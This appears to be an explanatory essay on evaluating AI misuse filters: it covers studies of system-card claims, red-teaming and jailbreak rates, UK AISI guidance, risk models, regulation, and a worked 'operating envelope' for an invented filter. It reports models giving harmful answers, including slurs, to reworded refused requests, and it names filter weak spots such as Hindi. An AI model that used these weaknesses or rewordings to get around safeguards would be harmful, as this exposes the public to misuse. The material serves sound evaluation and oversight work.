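In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewording had removed the request's original harmful purpose. In most of the others, the model had not really helped. In a general sample of rewordings, 89% kept the harmful purpose, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. This difference is expected because a model is most likely to answer a reworded prompt when the rewording has made it harmless. Even if all the cases the researchers could not settle were real failures, about four fifths of the flagged cases would still be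 false positives. The researchers did not check the responses that the classifiers had passed, so they may have missed other failures.

The 19 confirmed failures are about 0.6% of the rewordings of requests the model had refused. "Six of nine claims contradicted" sounds much worse because one failure is enough to contradict a claim and can count against several.

The result also depends on how the researchers read the claims. One claim, about Claude Opus 4.8's results on a benchmark of questions designed to reveal bias, is that the model's habit of not answering some of them "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". When the model listed ethnic slurs in a response, the researchers counted this as a counterexample. The response is a failure, but the benchmark does not ask for slurs. The researchers argue that the claim's final words apply beyond the benchmark, and the card's wording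 allows that reading. They agreed only moderately with one another about which claims a harmful answer would contradict (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The result therefore reflects loose wording in the cards as well as the models' behaviour.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) collected 74 claims from an older card and identified 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. The claims are spread very unevenly, with 29 bearing on chemical and biological capabilities and only one each on multilingual support and fairness. The card does not define fairness and supports it only with results from a bias benchmark.

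Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. One, for example, is that GPT-5 should resist jailbreaks at least as well as its predecessors. A weak filter could meet that requirement if the earlier filters were no better.

The card discusses chemical and biological risks together, but Khuu and colleagues found that the evidence for the two differs. The argument about chemical risks relies on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the argument about biological risks has three further lines of support. Half of the evidence on the two risks concerns safeguards. If the filter works only under certain conditions, much of the card's argument about these risks holds only under those conditions.

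### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A claim also has to identify the system it describes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies disclosed about models they sell access to. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can also use, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. No company gave outsiders a way to verify that the model, system prompt and classifiers in use were the ones it had evaluated.

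A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept one name through ten documented releases over 19 months. Filters can also differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Outsiders could test for such differences, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

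Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, so some companies may keep much better records internally. The hosting company Replicate publicly labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed. For a filter, the code would also have to cover the classifier's threshold and the system prompt.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

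The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start with what a filter has to achieve and then collect evidence. It has five steps:

1. State the requirements. A usage policy might forbid malicious cyberattacks, for example, so the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The institute advises adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes.
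2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of it or review the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep developing new jailbreaks.
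5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute sees value in outside review and in publishing the reasoning, with redactions if necessary.

The first step matters most for an operating envelope. "The safeguards must prevent cyberattacks" is a promise of zero failures, which no developer can keep. The requirement becomes testable when it specifies the attackers and assumptions, as in "A person without security training who spends up to 20 hours in the chat interface must not get working attack code." Testers then know whom to recruit and how long to let them try. They still need an acceptable failure rate, since someone in a large enough group will probably succeed.

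### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A developer cannot tell from a result such as "experts needed seven hours" whether seven hours is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case, or structured safety argument, meant to answer that question. The institute wrote the safety case with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

In the example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious person would need to get past them. Testing everything together is often impractical, so the developer may test parts separately and combine the results. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would reduce real misuse. The calculation also depends on tests of what the AI system can do and assumptions about who would misuse it.

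A much simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this works:

extra attacks per year = N × s × u

Here N is the number of people who would try to misuse the model each year, s is the share who would spend the effort needed to get past the filter, and u is how much the model's help raises each one's chance of a successful attack. Suppose N is 200 and u is 0.5 percentage points. If a jailbreak takes 10 hours and 20% of these people would persist that long, the model adds 0.2 attacks per year, or one every five years. If it takes 100 hours and 2% would persist, the model adds 0.02 attacks per year, or one every 50 years. A developer that accepts at most 0.1 added attacks per year could release the model with a filter that takes 100 hours to jailbreak, but not with one that takes 10.

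Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak for the second filter, and all 200 people can use it immediately. The rate rises to one extra attack per year until the developer fixes the filter. If attempts are spread evenly through the year and this happens once, the developer has to fix it in less than about 30 days to keep the yearly total below 0.1. The claim is therefore conditional on how fast the developer makes the fix. In the institute's example, the developer monitors risk continuously, for instance through a bounty programme, and improves the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

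Red-teaming provides only some of the numbers needed to estimate risk. It can show that a jailbreak takes 100 hours, but not how many malicious people there are or what share of them would work that long. If the estimate assumes that 2% would persist and 20% actually would, it is ten times too low. The method is therefore better for comparing two filters than for calculating an absolute risk. Writing the numbers down still helps, because critics can then dispute a particular assumption.

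### Safety cases at OpenAI

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines concern models in training, so they do not provide a safety case for a misuse filter.

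OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models through to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (a Japanese news report, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model. It investigates any safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and discloses it where possible and appropriate.

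For filters, the closest internal document is OpenAI's Safeguards Report. In an update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said these reports would explain how it designs safeguards and verifies that they work. An internal advisory group reviews them and recommends whether to deploy the model. A report could contain a complete operating envelope, but customers would benefit only if OpenAI published the conditions.

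### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring an operating envelope. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must supply instructions for use that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of all three throughout its life, and to be resilient against people who try to exploit its weaknesses.

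These articles apply to providers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and of safety components in regulated products. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so the articles usually do not cover its filter. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

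Other articles of the EU AI Act apply to developers of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign it must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

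The rules are less clear about changes after release. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly applies to further training of a model. Replacing a classifier or raising its threshold could take almost no computation and still greatly change what the filter lets through.

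OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law requires developers to list the languages and types of output that a new frontier model supports, but not an error rate for each. The framework covers what OpenAI calls "systemic" risks, which include the catastrophic risks in the California law. Such documents would do little to help a customer worried that a filter misses ordinary fraud.

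### A complete statement for an invented filter

None of these rules or documents provides a template for stating a filter's conditions. The example below states the conditions for an invented filter, Sieve 3.2, which protects an invented chatbot, Larch 2.

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Versions | Sieve 3.2 with a threshold of 0.4; Larch 2 as released on September 28, 2026; system prompt 14 |
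| Must block | Practical help with making or spreading biological weapons, as defined in a public list of 40 topics dated September 1, 2026 |
| May block | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens (left out of both error rates) |
| Excluded harms | Chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and single facts found in ordinary textbooks |
| Languages | English, Spanish, and Hindi in its own script |
| Media | Typed text, up to 4,000 words per message |
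| Use | Conversations of up to 20 messages, without tools |
| Accounts | Ordinary accounts, limited to 200 messages a day; vetted researchers have a separate statement |
| Unit of judgement | One conversation; the filter does not connect conversations |
| Attacker budget | One person with a biology degree, 50 hours, 2,000 messages, a general description of the filter and only chat access |
| Share of use covered | 88% of the conversations that users started in September 2026 |
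| Behaviour outside these conditions | The service declines files, longer messages and other languages, and ends conversations after 20 messages |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The developer then reports what it measured. A technique counts as a universal jailbreak here if it gets answers to at least eight of ten test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A narrow jailbreak gets between one and seven.

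| Test | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, English | 3 of 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 0.6% | October 5–9 |
| Harmful requests missed, Spanish | 6 of 1,500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.9% | October 5–9 |
| Harmful requests missed, Hindi | 18 of 1,500 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.9% | October 5–9 |
| Harmless conversations blocked, all users | 24 of 20,000 | 0.12% | 0.08% to 0.18% | October 12–13 |
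| Harmless questions blocked, biology students | 62 of 1,000 | 6.2% | 4.8% to 7.9% | October 12–13 |
| Requests in other languages wrongly accepted | 100 of 5,000 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.4% | October 14 |
| Testers who found a universal jailbreak | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% | October 5–23 |
| Testers who found a narrow jailbreak | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% | October 5–23 |

Confidence intervals assume independent trials, so the developer should also explain how it chose the requests and testers, how it checked the automated judge, and how well the same testers did against a filter known to be weak.

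The filter missed 27 of 4,500 harmful requests, so the same results would support the advertisement "blocks 99.4% of harmful requests". That claim would be true, but it omits that the miss rate in Hindi is six times the rate in English. A biology teacher reading it would also not learn that the filter blocks about one in 16 of students' harmless questions.

The statement includes a line about other languages because the limits depend on software that can make mistakes. The service tries to decline requests in Tamil, but its language check wrongly accepts 2% of them, and these reach a filter that nobody has tested in Tamil.

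A statement like this helps people interpret new findings. One missed request in Spanish is consistent with a miss rate of 0.4%. But if an outside group sent 500 new Spanish requests of the same kind and the filter missed 20, the rate would be 4%, far above the stated interval, and the developer would have to explain or withdraw the claim. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist 300 hours to find would not contradict a claim about 50 hours. But if the specialist published it, others could copy it in minutes, and the claim would no longer be a useful guide to the risk.

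### Events that void the statement

An expiry date alone is not enough, because a filter can change the day after its test. The developer of Sieve 3.2 could publish this list with the statement:

| Event | What lapses | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Larch | Everything | Repeats all tests |
| New classifier, threshold or system prompt | Everything | Repeats all tests, starting with the fixed sets of requests |
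| New tool, such as web search | Everything for conversations that can use the tool | Tests whole tasks, including instructions planted in web pages |
| New language | The red-teaming results | Measures both error rates in the new language and repeats the red-teaming |
| Published jailbreak that works | The red-teaming results | Announces the lapse, fixes the filter and hires new testers to attack the fixed version |
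| Change to the list of topics | Miss and false alarm rates, and the red-teaming results | Relabels the test requests and tests again |

Adding a language leaves the miss rates for English, Spanish and Hindi unchanged if the filter stays the same. However, attackers can now use the new language, which the 40 testers could not, so the red-teaming results no longer apply to the product.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar system for AI services in general, in which the developer's duty depends on the kind of change. The developer would have to re-evaluate a model if it gains a dangerous capability or its refusals change significantly on a fixed test. The developer would have to update the documentation if the model's behaviour drifts beyond a set limit on a large collection of prompts. It would also have to disclose, within a fixed time, any change it makes to a component such as a classifier,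 a tool or the system prompt.

Disclosing a safety filter's new classifier isn't enough without retesting, because the old error rates don't describe it. But retesting everything after each small change could discourage developers from fixing problems quickly. A reasonable compromise is to release an urgent fix immediately, mark the affected figures as lapsed, and publish new ones after retesting.

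Fixed tests also become less informative as developers optimise for them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use prompts the developer has not seen. They acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

### Objections to publishing the conditions

Critics can object that a full statement helps attackers. The statement for Sieve 3.2 reveals that the filter is weakest in Hindi and does not link one conversation to another, which could save an attacker some time.

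How much time a published statement saves attackers depends on the details it includes. Anyone with translation software can compare how the filter performs in three languages in an afternoon, so publishing that comparison gives attackers little they couldn't easily discover. Customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests, and some providers' terms discourage such testing. Naming an unsupported language does little harm if the service declines almost all requests in it. If the service accepts a language that nobody has tested, publishing that fact creates a risk, but the developer can remove that risk by testing or blocking the language.

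The objection is much stronger for the exact requests that got through the filter or the details of a jailbreak that still works. The developer should give these only to people who need them, such as government testers. The UK AI Security Institute also accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them. A public statement can give the error rates without the prompts. Developers can also plan for informed attackers, as Anthropic did in its 2025 bounty programme by telling participants how its filter was built.

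The opposite worry is that developers will use narrow wording to excuse failures. A company could promise protection only for short English messages from inexperienced users, then respond to every jailbreak by saying it fell outside those conditions.

Requiring developers to state the share of use that their conditions cover would expose some of this. If Sieve's statement covered 15% of conversations instead of 88%, customers would see that it was of little use to them. Attackers' conversations may all fall in the other 85%, so the statement also needs its line on how the filter behaves outside the conditions.

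A developer that publishes detailed limits before release cannot rewrite them after the first failure to exclude it. Anthropic did not publish detailed limits for Fable 5's cyber classifiers before release. Dated copies of older statements would also let customers notice if a developer dropped a language or a type of harm from the next version without saying so.

Even an honest and complete statement does not settle who is responsible for harm. If someone used Larch 2 to plan a chemical attack, the statement about Sieve would still be accurate, because it excludes chemical weapons. But people could reasonably ask why the company released the chatbot without protection against that use.
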